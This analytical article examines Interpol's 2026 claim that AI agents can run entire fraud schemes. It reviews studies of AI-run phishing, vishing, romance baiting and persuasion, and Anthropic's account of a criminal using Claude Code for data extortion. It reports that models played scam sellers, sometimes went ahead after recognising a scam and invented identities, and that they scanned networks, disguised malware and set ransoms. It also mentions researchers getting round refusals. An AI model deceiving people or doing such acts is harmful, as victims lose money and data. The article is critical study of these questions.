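# Interpol's 2026 warning that AI agents could industrialize financial crime

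## Interpol, organized fraud and AI before the warning

In March 2026 Interpol, the international police organization, warned in its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) that AI agents can already plan and carry out whole fraud schemes, and that fraud would grow sharply over the next three to five years. The assessment is the second edition of a study first issued in 2024. Its wording matters because a program that runs a fraud poses a different problem for the police than one that writes a fraudster's messages. As late as February 2026, Interpol's officials still described AI as a tool for human criminals.

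### What Interpol is and how it learns about crime

Interpol, formally the International Criminal Police Organization, dates from 1923 and has 196 member countries. Police officers and civilians staff its General Secretariat, which has its headquarters in Lyon, a second large complex in Singapore and several smaller offices. Each member country has a National Central Bureau, which national police officials run, usually from the ministry responsible for policing. According to Interpol, a secure network connects these bureaus to one another and to shared databases of names, fingerprints and stolen passports.

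According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* on Interpol, the organization has no law enforcement agents of its own and publishes Notices, its colour-coded alerts about people and crimes, when member countries ask for them. Each country decides under its own law what legal weight to give a Notice. The United States does not consider a Red Notice, which concerns a fugitive, sufficient grounds for an arrest.

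Neal Jetton, Interpol's director of cybercrime, described the same limits in *Q&A*, a late 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief. Interpol can put investigators in touch with a company or with another country's police, but it "can't compel" anyone to help. Its constitution also bars it from political, military, religious and racial matters, and it deals with criminals who want money. When a government reports a breach of its networks, Jetton has to ask Interpol's lawyers how far the organization may go before it hands the case back to the countries concerned.

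A threat assessment is analysts' judgement of which crimes do the most harm, who commits them and how they are changing. Jetton's directorate makes one every year by asking officers in member countries what they are seeing, then plans its training and operations around the answers. For the fraud assessment, Interpol used member countries' reports and its own databases, along with material from international organizations, academics and private companies. The assessment is incomplete because much fraud is never reported to Interpol. Many victims are ashamed and never go to the police.

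AI makes this harder because a victim can tell the police what a message said but will rarely know whether a person, a person with a chatbot or an autonomous program wrote it. Companies that build AI or track cybercrime are better placed to find out, and every footnote on the assessment's page about AI cites a company's publication. Interpol also states at the front of the assessment that the text was not formally edited and does not necessarily reflect the views of Interpol or its members. Such disclaimers are common in these publications, but they matter when a headline attributes the assessment's claims to Interpol.

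### Fraud, generative AI and AI agents

Interpol defines financial fraud broadly, as illegal activity that deceives a person or organization, to their detriment, for financial gain. The assessment covers investment, romance and identity fraud, impersonation of banks, officials or relatives, and business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier so that an employee sends them a payment. Nearly all of these rely on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money, information or access. The assessment excludes fraud against governments.

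Interpol also counts sextortion as fraud. This is the threat to publish sexual images, real or AI-made, unless the victim pays. It is a form of blackmail, which relies more on fear than on deceit. This loose definition of fraud matters somewhat here because the assessment's passage on AI agents ends with a ransom note.

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request, including deepfakes, which imitate real people. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and choosing its next action with little human direction. If a tenant with a broken boiler asks a generative AI system for a letter to the landlord, the system writes one, but the tenant still has to find the address, send the letter and chase the reply. An agent told to get the boiler repaired could look up the address, send the letter, read the answer, agree a date for the plumber and write again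 if nobody came.

Agents usually contain a generative model, so they differ from chatbots less in technology than in who picks the next step. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a fluent email in Portuguese still has to choose the victim, answer the victim's questions and collect the money. This is AI-enabled fraud, which means any fraud in which criminals use AI for at least one task. Saying that an agent ran the scheme means that software made those choices as well.

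### How organized fraud worked before agents

Romance baiting, in which a criminal builds a false relationship to draw the victim into a fake investment, involves nearly all the stages of an organized fraud. The criminal finds people on social media, on dating apps or through direct messages, and gains their trust before mentioning a cryptocurrency opportunity. The victim then installs an investment app that the criminals control and that displays invented profits. Interpol notes that in many investment frauds, the criminals return the first deposit with a supposed gain so that the victim will invest a larger sum. They then cut off access and keep the money.

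To put the stolen money out of reach, criminals pass it through money mules, people who let others use their bank accounts for stolen funds, and increasingly through cryptocurrency. Fraudsters posing as lawyers or police officers later contact some victims again and offer to recover the loss for a fee.

Criminals prepare differently when they target a business. European police told Interpol that offenders study a company's hierarchy, writing style and payment patterns before making contact. In 2023 a workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million after an email that appeared to come from its investment manager redirected a payment. The thieves moved the money through several intermediary accounts and tried to send it to cryptocurrency exchanges and to banks in China, Singapore and Nigeria. US investigators traced proceeds to seven American bank accounts, and the Justice Department went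 to court to recover more than $5 million.

Groups divide this work among specialists. In a South American case that Interpol describes, some members used stolen personal data to take over victims' phone numbers and receive the security codes sent by their banks. A technician defeated fingerprint checks, recruiters chose and impersonated the victims, and shopkeepers laundered the proceeds through purchases. Interpol does not mention AI in its account of the case.

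Winning a stranger's trust takes many hours of conversation. Scam centres, sites where many people carry out online fraud, supply that labour. The workers are often trafficked and coerced. Recruiters lure them with false job advertisements, and guards or debts keep them from leaving.

 

Interpol says the gangs hold these workers and force them to commit fraud, but it does not detail how the gangs control them. Hundreds of thousands of people work in the centres, many of them forced to. By late 2025, the trafficked workers were of nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 at the start of the year.

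The first centres clustered in Southeast Asia and held mostly Chinese-speaking workers. Since 2022 traffickers have brought people there from South America, Western Europe and eastern Africa, and police have reported new centres in the Middle East, Central America and West Africa. This is partly because gangs that target South America want workers who speak Spanish or Portuguese. In joint operations against compounds in Myanmar between February and December 2025, China, Myanmar and Thailand demolished 635 buildings at a site called KK Park and detained 14,000 foreigners. But Interpol found that the centres were still spreading.

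Scam centres differ by region. Those in Europe look more like high-pressure sales offices, and police seldom link them to trafficking. In West and Central Africa, local networks posing as sales companies make recruits deceive their own families and friends, using little more technology than messaging apps and mobile money. There are few reliable figures for the industry's total takings. The U.S. Institute of Peace conservatively estimated that criminal networks running scams and illegal online gambling were stealing $64 billion a year worldwide at the end of 2023, a figure Bloomberg's reporters cite in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*.

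Fraud-as-a-service is the sale or rental of ready-made fraud tools and services to other criminals. The marketplaces that Interpol describes offer fake trading platforms, chatbots for talking to victims, money laundering and phishing kits, which are packages for stealing passwords through false emails and websites. In one case, networks in Eastern Europe sold phishing kits to gangs running scam centres in Southeast Asia, and the gangs used networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds. Jetton warned that even low-skilled criminals can now buy what they need on the dark web, according to a report by the news agency AFP in the Taipei Times (2026). AFP's reporters compared the syndicates to multinational firms in the version that Arab News ran as *Interpol backroom warriors fight cyber criminals ‘weaponizing’ AI* (2026).

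In the March 2026 statement launching Interpol's new assessment, Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza attributed "the industrialization of fraud" to AI, cheap digital tools and closer collaboration among criminals. The last two trends were well under way before AI agents entered the discussion.

### Interpol on AI, from 2024 to February 2026

Urquiza's predecessor, Jürgen Stock, launched the first edition in London on 11 March 2024, at a fraud summit organized by the British government. Interpol (2024) announced that AI, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and cryptocurrencies, combined with rented criminal services, had made fraud more sophisticated and professional. It said that this cost criminals fairly little and required no advanced technical skills. Stock spoke of an epidemic that would only get worse without urgent action.

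So the argument that AI makes fraud cheaper and easier was two years old by the time of the warning, but the argument about agents was newer. The 2024 announcement does not mention software that selects victims or carries out a scheme by itself. Interpol released the full report only to law enforcement. That report may discuss agents, but if so, the subject was not prominent enough to be included in the published findings. Interpol (2026) summarized the first edition again on 12 February 2026, after a meeting in Brussels to prepare for the next fraud summit. That summary names phishing, investment scams, identity theft and fraud with deepfakes, but not agents.

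In November 2025, between the two editions, Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. This news might have changed the tone. The Cipher Brief's interview with Jetton opens with it, but the editors wrote that opening, and Jetton's answers were not Interpol's response to the attack. He had spoken the month before, at a cybersecurity forum in Riyadh, and did not mention agents. The attack was also state espionage, the kind of case Interpol tends to avoid because of its neutrality rule.

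Jetton described AI that made phishing emails more efficient and effective, and tools that let people without much technical ability commit fraud at scale. Jetton was the only pessimist on a panel whose other members came from private companies, and said this was because criminals were adopting the technology faster than the police usually could. Jetton thought AI-produced malware would be a problem in the future.

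By February 2026, Interpol was describing the threat in stronger terms. Jetton told AFP that criminals' "weaponisation of AI" was the biggest threat Interpol was seeing and that the volume of attacks was the greatest worry, Digital Journal reported. The examples were still familiar, such as well-written phishing emails and fake videos of famous people recommending investments.

Jetton and Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst who works on human trafficking, went further in a Bloomberg report that The Star published, saying that cheap AI was helping scam centres survive crackdowns. Operators who can expand at low cost and quickly switch targets and locations have less to fear from being caught. Baroud said analysts used to rely on mistakes to spot the false job advertisements that draw workers in, but a gang can now produce a realistic one within seconds. Julia Dickson of the Center for Strategic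 and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, said language models let scammers write convincingly in languages they barely know, which eases the shortage of suitable workers. All three are close to the problem, but they gave no figures to support these observations.

Jetton came closest to describing a fraud that runs itself when Bloomberg's reporters also asked about the workforce. Jetton had seen no fall in trafficking so far but could imagine one, since gangs might see less reason to move people across borders and bribe officials if AI let them manage with fewer workers. "For the worker bees, I would see a decrease in them over time," Jetton said. In this forecast, AI takes over much of the conversation with victims, but a human organization still runs the fraud, with people recruiting, coordinating, handling the money, dealing with the mules, and doing some engineering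 at the start.

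## Experiments on whether AI can run a scam, 2024 to 2026

Jetton's forecast that scam centres will need fewer workers depends on AI being able to do what those workers do, which is mostly to persuade strangers to trust them. Researchers have tested parts of this since 2024. Because they cannot steal from participants, they replace the harmful part of the crime with a safe substitute, such as an invented password, a click on a link or a donation to charity. Some also gave people the same task, which makes it easier to tell whether AI can do the work as well as human scammers or would be worse but cheaper.

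### Phone calls and emails in 2024

Vishing is phishing by telephone, in which a caller talks people into revealing passwords or other private information. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated caller and paid 240 people to play employees of an invented company, with access to invented secrets. The caller got sensitive information from 52% of them. The share was 77% among participants who had heard nothing about the risk and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. About two-thirds of participants found the conversation realistic, but fewer than half found the caller credible and trustworthy. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

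The researchers warn against applying these figures directly to real life. Someone playing an employee has nothing to lose by reading out a made-up password, and may feel they are being paid to go along with the call. The four groups of participants received different amounts of warning, but all spoke to a machine, so the experiment doesn't show how a human caller would have done.

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could carry out the actions a phone scammer performs while the victim is still on the line, such as logging into the victim's account. A researcher played a credulous victim who handed over whatever the agent requested, so the experiment did not test persuasion. The agents attempted five kinds of scam, five times each, on real websites and apps, and succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts. They did best at stealing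 the login to an email account, which worked three times in five. A bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes, and succeeded only once, moving real money.

Of the experiments described here, Fang and colleagues' came closest to emptying an account. Many of the failures occurred because the agents misheard usernames and passwords, and others because the bank's web pages were complicated. The overall success rate was 36%, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest because later agents almost certainly do better, as Fang and colleagues expected. The experiment did not test whether a suspicious person would have stayed on the phone.

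Email was the first area with a direct comparison between AI and human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, studied spear phishing, which means phishing tailored to its recipient. Their 101 participants came mostly from universities, had stated their affiliation and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups and counted who clicked on a link:

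| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control: an ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The AI system also searched the web for each participant and found accurate, useful information in 88% of cases. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the same research and writing by hand, while the automated version cost about four cents per email.

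The AI matched the experts' click rate, but the two did different tasks. The experts sent one message about research positions to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different message for each person. One message could suit everybody because they all had some link to a university, and Heiding and colleagues expected it to do worse with a more varied audience. With only about 25 people per group, the study could have missed anything but a large difference between the experts and the AI. The saving in time is much more certain. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites a larger study, of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organization also worked as well as those of communications professionals. That 2026 paper itself deals with the code of fake websites, which coding agents can write.

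The 2024 study also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this figure comes from a model, not from the participants. The researchers assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. They had no reliable figure for how many clicks end in a theft, so they used the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. An American phisher using AI would have earned less than the average US wage at the lowest rate and about $310 an hour more than that wage at the highest. The estimate is weak evidence of actual profits because it depends so heavily on the rate chosen.

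### Older volunteers and romance baiting in 2025

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on older people, whom fraudsters often target. They recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sent them 268 emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked. This is far below the 54% in the earlier study, but the messages were less personal and the participants knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have put them on guard. The study had no human-written emails for comparison.

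One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently nearly lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. None of the email experiments includes a bank, so they leave out an obstacle that real fraudsters face.

Cheaper labour would matter most in romance baiting, which takes weeks of conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines how the work is organized and then whether AI could do it. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the workforce found victims and built trust by text message, largely from scripts. The remaining 13% managed the business, ran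 the technology, laundered the money and talked victims into the big investments.

The 87% has become the paper's best-known figure, as a measure of how much scam labour AI could take over. It describes one division, and other scam centres may well have a different mix. But insiders agreed that low-level workers win the victim's trust, then hand the victim to a senior specialist who extracts the money. Managers considered this last stage too valuable to leave to beginners, and Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep doing it even if AI takes over the rest.

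From late 2024, the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they spoke to in this period used it daily, mostly to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies for a worker to paste into the chat. Some reported small trials in which one worker handled several conversations at once. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, mainly, they said, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

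The researchers told volunteers they would be texting with two people every day for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished. Both partners followed a similar plan for building trust, drawn from real scams but limited to friendship, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers trusted the AI more, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and sent it most of their messages. 46% complied with the AI's request to install the app, and 18% with the human's.

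In a group of 22, that is roughly ten people against four. The comparison was also not quite fair. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different excuse, and some volunteers may have had more use for one app than the other. The result on trust is stronger because it draws on several established questionnaires and does not depend on the app.

A bigger uncertainty is how the AI would compare with real scam workers. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their ordinary work. Real scam workers have months of practice and work under threat. The AI may have outdone the recruits simply because they were distracted. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so neither the AI nor the recruits had to persuade a stranger to reply, which is presumably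 where most real attempts fail. Even so, the AI kept up a false identity for a week with people who did not expect to be talking to an AI. Some of them had doubts, but nearly all of those who did concluded that they were talking to a person.

### Persuading people to part with money in 2026

Several newer studies measure people's opinions or stated intentions, which are easier to test safely than their actions. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated emails without knowing that the study was about AI. They found AI-written spear phishing less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, less suspicious than harmless ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested which workplace details make an AI-written message convincing, but its participants knew the messages were simulated and only stated whether they would open the link. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful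 Manipulation* (2026) used a task closer to investment fraud, in which people talked to an AI and then divided money among several fictitious funds.

The last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) involved real money. The team, partly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted by text with an AI, some with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

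People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, over three times the increase of about 7 pence among people who had talked to a canvasser. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but its advantage over the canvassers came more from larger donations. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations.

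This is good evidence that AI can persuade people to hand over a small sum. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams as a possible use of such systems, because a shortage of human workers has long limited scams. But donating to Save the Children differs from paying a fraudster in ways that probably matter a lot. The charity is real and well known. The money was a bonus that participants had just received, and nobody could lose more than £1. They had signed up for research, so they had reason to think the offer was genuine. A fraudster has to find people who will answer at all, then persuade them to send their savings to an unfamiliar account despite their own doubts and possibly those of a relative or a bank.

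A fraudster has one advantage over a charity, the freedom to lie. In the team's other experiments, where AI tried to change people's political views, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. These experiments also suggest that AI did so well because it wrote faster and at greater length. It answered almost instantly, at an average of 294 words, while expert debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared.

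That limit matters for romance baiting, because victims would soon suspect a supposed lover who replies with 300 words in under a second. The AI in the 2025 trial wrote short messages at a human pace and still won more trust than its human counterparts, though those humans were beginners. No experiment has yet compared an AI that texts like a person with an experienced scammer.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by contrast, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with an AI, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people chose to give. The setting was much more honest than a scam, because everyone knew whether they were talking to a human or a machine, and the AI was there to advise rather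 than to raise as much as possible. Still, the study shows that talking to an AI does not by itself make people generous, and much depends on the AI's goal.

### Whether current models will take part

In several of the earlier experiments, the researchers first had to get round a model's refusals. Developers have worked on such refusals for years, and if they held, a criminal would have to use models that lack them. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tests whether refusals hold by examining how far a model will assist a human fraudster over a series of requests. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested instead whether a model will run the scam itself.

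Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested AI models on a petty fraud common on online marketplaces, in which a seller offers furniture for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten current models played the seller, and each model also played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Eight models played the scammer almost every time. xAI's Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse often stepped out of its role to warn the buyer.

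Refusals were a poor measure of how much harm a model did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it dropped the fraudulent part and agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. In 133 conversations, 25 of them with Opus as the seller, the model recognized a possible scam but went ahead, and the buyer paid. The models often justified this by citing their own good intentions, as in the line that gave the paper its title, a promise they couldn't keep because they had no furniture and no way to deliver it.

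When the seller went along with the scam, the three more trusting types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of conversations. The guarded type, which wanted some sign of a real person who could be found again, paid in only 21%. The most compliant model got the guarded buyer to pay in 19 of 30 conversations, usually by inventing a name or phone number, so a name and number that a stranger gives in a chat offer little protection.

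These percentages describe how AI models treat each other, and Squire warns against applying them to people. The instructions told the buyers that they were in a simulation, that they wanted the furniture, and that they should pay once certain conditions were met. Because the same model played both buyer and seller, a high score could mean that the seller was skilful or that the buyer was gullible. In one conversation the buyer paid despite a genuine warning from the seller. It thought the warning was an attempt to tamper with its instructions, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make.

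The 1,200 conversations cost about $18 in total. With the four cheapest models, each payment obtained cost less than half a cent, against a fee of $35 or $70. Insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that AI was still more expensive than trafficked workers. Squire's conversations usually reached a payment within three or four turns, so the cost of weeks of romance baiting can't be estimated from them. But for short scams at least, the cost of the conversation is no longer much of an obstacle.

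Other simulations cover more of the fraud but are even less realistic. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed groups of malicious agents on an artificial social network, where they could post, send private messages, plan together and receive simulated payments. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) used a similar set-up to model a fraud from beginning to end. These simulations can show how agents might divide the work, but not whether they would fool anyone.

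### The money

The experiments with people did not test laundering the stolen money. Squire left out opening marketplace accounts, posting listings and moving the money, and Gressel and colleagues ended their experiment with an app. The bank transfer in 2024 went through, but nobody had to hide it from the bank or the police. Testing this realistically would mean recruiting money mules or deceiving banks, which could itself be a crime.

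Most research on AI and money laundering is meant to help investigators. *AMLNet* (2025) generates artificial transactions, including laundering patterns, to improve the systems that detect them. Its simulated launderers follow rules that experts wrote, so it does not show that an AI agent could devise a laundering scheme itself. *AMLBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents trace stolen cryptocurrency in 24 real cases, the largest of which involves about 2.6 million transfers. An agent that traces money well might also help to hide it, but nobody has shown this.

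No experiment with people has combined the stages into a complete fraud either. The table shows how far each stage has been tested.

| Stage of the fraud | Who or what took part | What the tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Researching targets and sending the first message | People (Heiding and colleagues; Heiding and Lermen) | Anything after the click |
| Obtaining secrets by phone | People playing a role (Figueiredo and colleagues) | Real secrets and a human caller for comparison |
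| Building trust over several days | People (Gressel and colleagues) | Experienced scammers and victims who were free to ignore them |
| Asking for money | People, for a real charity (Hackenburg and colleagues); AI buyers only, for a scam (Squire) | People facing a fraudulent request |
| Taking money out of the victim's account | A researcher playing the victim (Fang and colleagues) | A victim who needed persuading |
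| Coordinating a group of fraudsters | Simulation only (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*; *When AI Agents Collude Online*) | People and real money |
| Receiving the money through mules or other accounts | No realistic test | Everything beyond simulated payments |
| Laundering the money | No test of an AI agent as the launderer | Everything beyond rule-based simulation and tracing by investigators |

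## The 2025 extortion case behind Interpol's claim about AI agents

Interpol supports its paragraph on criminal AI agents with a real crime rather than an experiment. The paragraph's only footnote begins "For an example see" and cites Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). The example is a data extortion campaign in which a criminal stole files from a series of organizations and demanded payment not to publish them.

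### What the criminal did, and what Claude did

The criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent that Anthropic sells to programmers, to break into computer networks in several countries. Anthropic believes the campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen files included bank details, patient records and defence documents under US export controls. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, so there may have been more victims.

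The criminal only threatened to publish victims' files, whereas ransomware gangs usually lock them. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, though a few were higher, and victims had two or three days to pay. It was unclear how many paid.

According to Anthropic, Claude made many of the decisions, including how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the demand. It read the stolen financial records to decide how much a victim could pay. It also drew up a "profit plan" for each victim, which compared blackmailing the organization with selling the data or threatening individuals named in it.

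The human operator started the campaign, set its aims and gave Claude a standing file of instructions. The file included preferred methods and rules for choosing targets, and falsely described the work as authorized security testing. The company treats the file as guidance that still left Claude many choices. Anthropic's account does not cover negotiations with victims or the movement of any payment, which the experiments also left out.

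Anthropic's automatic safeguards do not seem to have caught the campaign. While discussing a different case, the company mentions that its investigators found "the first case" through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning people went looking for signs of abuse. Anthropic then banned the accounts, began building an automatic filter for this kind of activity and added another detection method. It also gave technical details to the authorities, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the summary it published alongside the report. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the culprit appeared to be an individual hacker outside the United States, according to Gizmodo.

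The public account of the case comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which named neither the hacker nor the victims. The company could see what the hacker asked for and what Claude did, but it saw much less of what happened to the victims afterwards. The ransom notes in its report are simulations that Anthropic's staff wrote after studying the real files. They illustrate the method, but readers cannot tell from them how frightening the real notes were.

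### How Interpol turned the case into a general claim

Interpol writes that AI agents "can autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes" and then lists six stages. All six appear in Anthropic's account, in much the same order:

| Stage in Interpol's paragraph | What Claude did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance of victims | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points |
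| Harvesting of credentials | Collected usernames and passwords |
| Infiltration of systems | Assisted during live break-ins and disguised malware |
| Selection of high-value data | Chose, extracted and sorted the files |
| Calculation of ransom amounts | Analysed the victims' stolen financial records |
| Writing of ransom notes | Wrote alarming notes tailored to each victim |

Some of the wording matches too. Interpol writes "calculation of optimal ransom amounts based on financial analysis", and Anthropic writes "calculating optimal ransom amounts based on financial analysis". Both also describe the ransom notes as "visually alarming". Interpol's list follows this case so closely that it is probably a description of it. However, the footnote cites the case only as an example, and Interpol may well have had others from police files that it could not publish.

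Interpol changed Anthropic's account in three ways. It replaced extortion with fraud. It left out the human operator and described entire schemes as autonomous, whereas Anthropic had described a criminal directing Claude and written that AI could perform "complex operations autonomously". It also turned an account of what one person did into a statement about what AI agents can do "today".

Interpol makes the claim even more strongly in the key findings at the front of the assessment, where it says, without a footnote, that agents can run fraud campaigns "from start to finish". In the next sentence it reports a global surge in "these AI-enhanced fraud schemes". Its examples are sextortion and impersonation, including fake kidnappings, which depend on faked images and voices. A hurried reader could easily conclude that fraud run by agents is surging, but Interpol gives no evidence of that.

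### Whether extortion counts as fraud

Interpol defines fraud by deception, but a victim of data extortion pays because the criminal really does have the files and can publish them. The 2025 case involved some deception, much of it aimed at machines. The operator lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude disguised malware as ordinary Microsoft software, but neither deception persuaded anyone to hand over money.

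In Interpol's defence, its categories are wider than its definition of fraud. They include sextortion, which it reports scam centres switch to when an investment scam fails. If blackmail over intimate pictures belongs in a fraud assessment, it is hard to see why blackmail over patient records does not. The comparison is imperfect, because sextortion in these centres usually begins with a false identity and a false romance, and the hacker needed neither.

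The case fits better under Interpol's section on identity fraud, which Interpol describes as taking and using someone's personal information for illicit gain. This includes information stolen by breaking into a computer system, even if the person was never contacted. The hacker stole personal information in bulk, and the profit plans included selling it to other criminals. On this reading, the case involves at least the first part of identity fraud, the theft of the information. Interpol also requires somebody to misuse the data to commit fraud, and Anthropic does not report that this happened.

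So the label is defensible, but a larger problem is that extortion and most fraud need different skills. Most of the staff in the scam division that Gressel and colleagues described worked on winning strangers' trust. Claude instead broke into networks, sorted files and wrote threats for the hacker, so the case doesn't show whether AI can win a stranger's trust. The experiments suggest that AI is rather good at this, but Interpol does not cite them in its paragraph on agents.

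### The fraud cases in the same report

The report Interpol cited contains clearer examples of fraud a few pages later. Anthropic describes a chat service on the messaging app Telegram that was sold specifically to people running romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models, produced images for fake profiles and advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. Its users targeted people in the United States, Japan and South Korea, often in languages the scammers did not speak well. Romance scams deceive people for money, and Interpol devotes much of its assessment to this kind of crime.

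But the service is a poor example of an agent. In the one exchange Anthropic reproduces, a user asks for a compliment to give a potential victim. The scammer evidently still chose the target, carried on the conversation and asked for the money.

The report's longest fraud case concerns North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They used it to invent careers, prepare for interviews, write code and answer colleagues' messages. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding down a job. AI helped at every stage of the deception, but people still requested each piece of help. The employers also received work that satisfied them, so the financial harm is less obvious than in an ordinary scam. Interpol may have had another reason to avoid this example, because the wages go to a government's weapons programme and Interpol's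 neutrality rule keeps it out of such matters.

Three smaller cases come from the supply side of fraud. One criminal had Claude build profiles of potential victims from stolen records of their computer use. Another used Claude Code to run a shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards. A third sold synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details. Interpol's member countries report seeing such identities more often. It is hard to say more about the third case because Anthropic repeated the description of the credit card shop under that case's heading, apparently by mistake.

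Anthropic's summary says the full report covers "the use of multiple AI agents to commit fraud", which is exactly the example Interpol needed. The closest case in the report is the romance service, which used several models, but these answered requests from scammers. Interpol could therefore cite either the extortion case, which involved an agent but may not count as fraud, or one of several fraud cases that people were plainly running. It chose the extortion case and described it as fraud.

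### How far Claude acted alone

Anthropic's statements about the operator's role are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 the company wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security site OODA Loop. Someone who had read only these two statements could reasonably have made Interpol's claim.

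Anthropic's emphasis had changed three months later, when its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) compared the extortion case, which the company said it had identified in June, with the Chinese spying operation it had just uncovered. The paper said that in the extortion case "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". It called the spying operation the first documented cyberattack that AI had largely carried out without human intervention at scale, implying that the extortion campaign did not meet that description.

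The spying case better shows what greater independence looks like. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It gave no comparable figures for the extortion case.

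Anthropic's statements can be read as consistent. "End-to-end" may mean that Claude worked on every stage of the crime, which it could have done while a person kept directing it. Interpol would then be roughly right to call the scheme "entire", except for collecting the money, but wrong to call it autonomous. Autonomy can fairly be treated as a matter of degree, though. An employee who decides how to break in, what to steal and how much to demand has a good deal of it, even if a boss picks the victims and can stop the job. But Interpol's readers included police forces and governments, who could take "autonomously" to mean that there was nobody to arrest behind each campaign.

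According to the footnote, Interpol consulted the August report on 1 February 2026, more than two months after Anthropic published the comparison. Interpol does not mention the comparison. The spying case would have supported the word "autonomously" much better, but it involved espionage, not fraud.

### From one case to what agents can do

If an agent carried out most of a data extortion campaign in 2025, that one case proves agents could do so then, even if other criminals had not tried it. Police also have good reason to warn about a method before it becomes common. But what the case proves possible depends on who was directing the agent. If that person was highly skilled, less skilled criminals might not be able to do the same with an agent.

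Accounts differ on how skilled the extortionist was. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a cybercriminal "with limited technical skills". Anthropic had called the same person "a sophisticated cybercriminal", and Klein cited the case as an example of how one skilled individual could now do the work of a team. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic also said that AI can supply instant expertise, and the same report described a different criminal who could not write ransomware without Claude. On Anthropic's account, though, the extortion case is stronger evidence that AI multiplies a capable hacker's output than that a beginner could have done the same.

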